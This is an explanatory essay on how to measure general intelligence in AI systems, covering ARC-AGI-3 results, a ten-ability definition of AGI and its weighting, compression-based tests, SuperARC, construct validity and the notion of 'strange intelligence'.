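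When ARC-AGI-3 launched, all the leading models that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

| Model | Standard set-up | Keeping its earlier reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | no score given |
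| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

AI systems now also score highly on the older tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 competition requires entrants to run open-source systems without internet access. The winning team announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) that it had solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a special set-up.

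### What counts as the system

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% or 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material when it grew too long. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly, so the higher score is probably the better estimate of what the model can do. Chollet accepted settings that are available to every customer and not designed for the test, provided that testers report them along with the cost.

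He rejected software built for the benchmark itself because its engineers supply the skill, as they did with Deep Blue. For example, with a hand-crafted program around it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's engineers knew and 0% on one they did not.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. It counts actions in the game but not the computation between them, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. It also leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which the testers try to make irrelevant by keeping the games unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, argue that computational efficiency is not part of intelligence, since we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their definition therefore does not support Warwick Powell's objection to the percolation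 proof, which he based on energy use.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at cognitive tasks. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They used a statistical method called factor analysis to group tests on which the same people tend to do well, such as different vocabulary tests. The paper adapts these groups into ten abilities worth ten percentage points each, so a total of 100% means AGI.

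| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-5. The profile is still informative because it shows that a model can score full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering new information.

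*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with using a list of abilities that psychologists had already fixed, which prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing a machine fail at it. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests for machines and how to weight them. They also left out acting independently and did not state whether it is enough for a model to succeed when a person prompts it.

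Reynolds objects to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025). A system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage gets nine points from the two, but he doubts that something unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 44%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give it zero. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, though, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

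Reynolds also writes that models use very long inputs or outside storage "to fake persistence". Here Reynolds applies an informal test while criticizing a formal one. If an AI agent writes down a correction and follows it a month later, it has retained the correction, much as a person with a diary does. An examiner who wants to test memory without notes can forbid them, but should forbid them for people too.

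Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills from their definition because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Yet a deaf mathematician would lose points for auditory processing and could never reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that the 100% standard is for AI systems and was never meant to rank people, but that would mean a total below 100% can't by itself show that something lacks general intelligence.

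### Compression and prediction

Another group of tests uses the connection between prediction and compression. If a program predicts the next letter of a text with probability *p*, it needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store that letter, so a letter given a 50% chance takes one bit and a letter given a 12.5% chance takes three. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller. Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace Turing's imitation game with a test of how far a machine can compress text. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People needed only about one, because they can also use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument.

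Anyone can run this compression test, and it gives a score instead of a pass or fail. It also suits language models well, since pretraining lowers the average of essentially the same quantity that the test measures. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. They also noted that a young child knows a lot about how to deal with the world but could use little of that knowledge to compress an encyclopedia.

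SuperARC, a test by the computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues, requires a system to predict how a sequence of digits continues or to write a program that produces the sequence. It uses no ordinary text and, despite its name, none of Chollet's grids. For 0101010101010101, "print 01 eight times" is a good answer, whereas a program that lists the digits gets little credit because it captures no pattern. Testers can generate new sequences indefinitely, so developers can't train a model on all the answers.

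The language models that Zenil and colleagues tested did poorly, and newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. The team's own method did better on short sequences. It relies on a large precomputed collection of the outputs of very small programs, which is an excellent way to find the shortest program that produces a short sequence. But the method can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so its success is a reason to doubt that the test measures general intelligence. Concluding that whatever wins at this task must be generally intelligent would repeat the mistake people made about chess.

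### Checking whether a test measures intelligence

An intelligence test has construct validity if it really measures intelligence, and psychologists check this in several ways. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same trait, and should not depend on something irrelevant, such as eyesight in a written arithmetic test. They should also predict something outside the test, as children's IQ scores predict how well they will do at school. Legg and Hutter point out that such an outcome is much harder to find for animals. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, for example, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth.

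A test can also be valid for people but not for machines. Repeating a long list of digits backwards tests a person's working memory, but a few lines of code can do it perfectly. Exam questions have a similar problem, called Potemkin understanding, in which a model answers correctly without understanding the concept being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore can't assume that a test of human reasoning also measures reasoning in GPT-5, however well psychologists have validated it.

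The ARC-AGI-3 results also need scrutiny because Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is evidence that some of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was specific to the type of game, though one private benchmark isn't enough to determine how much.

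*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) questions instead whether models that solve ARC puzzles find the rule a person would find. Nearly all evaluations give models the grids as text, while people see pictures, so a model could find a pattern in the numbers that happens to produce the right grid. To check whether a model reasons as people do, an evaluator should ask for the rule and test it on further grids. The further grids are enough if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

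Many benchmarks are weaker than these. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found that many measured loosely defined qualities, or used tasks and scoring that did not support the conclusions people drew. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 71% is better than one that scores 69% or whether the difference is due to chance.

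### Strange intelligence

All these measures produce a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence can't be reduced to one without arbitrary choices. Much like Legg and Hutter's informal definition, they treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. One model could put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model could give a very different result.

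Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another across all computable environments, if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition avoids weighting the environments, but it cannot rank the agents because for any strategy, however silly, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternative. Such comparisons work only for a limited list of tasks, as when GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities.

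A single number can still be useful if abilities are correlated. They are to some extent in people, which is why an IQ score can predict performance on tasks outside the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this carries over to machines. Language models already score above the human average on some IQ tests, but this doesn't justify inferring that they share the other abilities of people with such scores. Researchers could test how useful a single score is for AI by giving many models a large set of varied tasks and checking how well each model's average on half of them predicts its results on the rest.

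Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar or strange depending on how much it resembles ours. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures, sometimes in the same subject. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes that no person would notice. Critics take this as proof that the classifier never learned what the objects are, but researchers have found that classifiers can respond consistently to image features that people don't see. People also badly misjudge optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

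*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. It notes that tasks that are hard for people are not reliably hard for AI, and argues that a system that succeeds at what people find difficult and fails at what they find easy must be relying on surface features. That is one possible explanation. But a bat that navigates by sonar and can't read a map has a similar profile by human standards, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the bat's or the system's ability is superficial. Testing this would require varying the surface features to see whether the successes disappear.

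Defenders of strange intelligence could also use the idea to excuse every failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by holding that neither one bizarre error nor one brilliant result settles whether a system is generally intelligent. They allow that a system could be too narrow to count as generally intelligent, but they don't specify how broad it must be, so anyone using their definition as a test has to list the goals and environments beforehand.

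### Precision and the choice of definition

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, explains the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be exact, simple, useful for finding general laws, and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. Officials could measure this to a hundredth of a second, and most machines would fail, but it would have nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence. Carnap thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong. Zoologists made a good one when they stopped counting whales as fish, even though whales fit the older idea of a fish as something that lives in the sea.

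By these standards, universal intelligence is exact and general but impossible to calculate. The ARC tests are easy to run and a machine can clearly fail them, as every leading model did in March 2026, but they cover only a small part of what people call intelligence. The ten abilities cover more of it and tie the result to human psychology. Evidence can show that a test is unreliable, that a machine was trained for it, or that its scores predict nothing else, but it can't determine how much memory should count compared with mathematics. A hospital that needs an assistant to keep track of patients for months and a mathematician who wants help with a proof could weight the same ten scores differently and rank two systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake.
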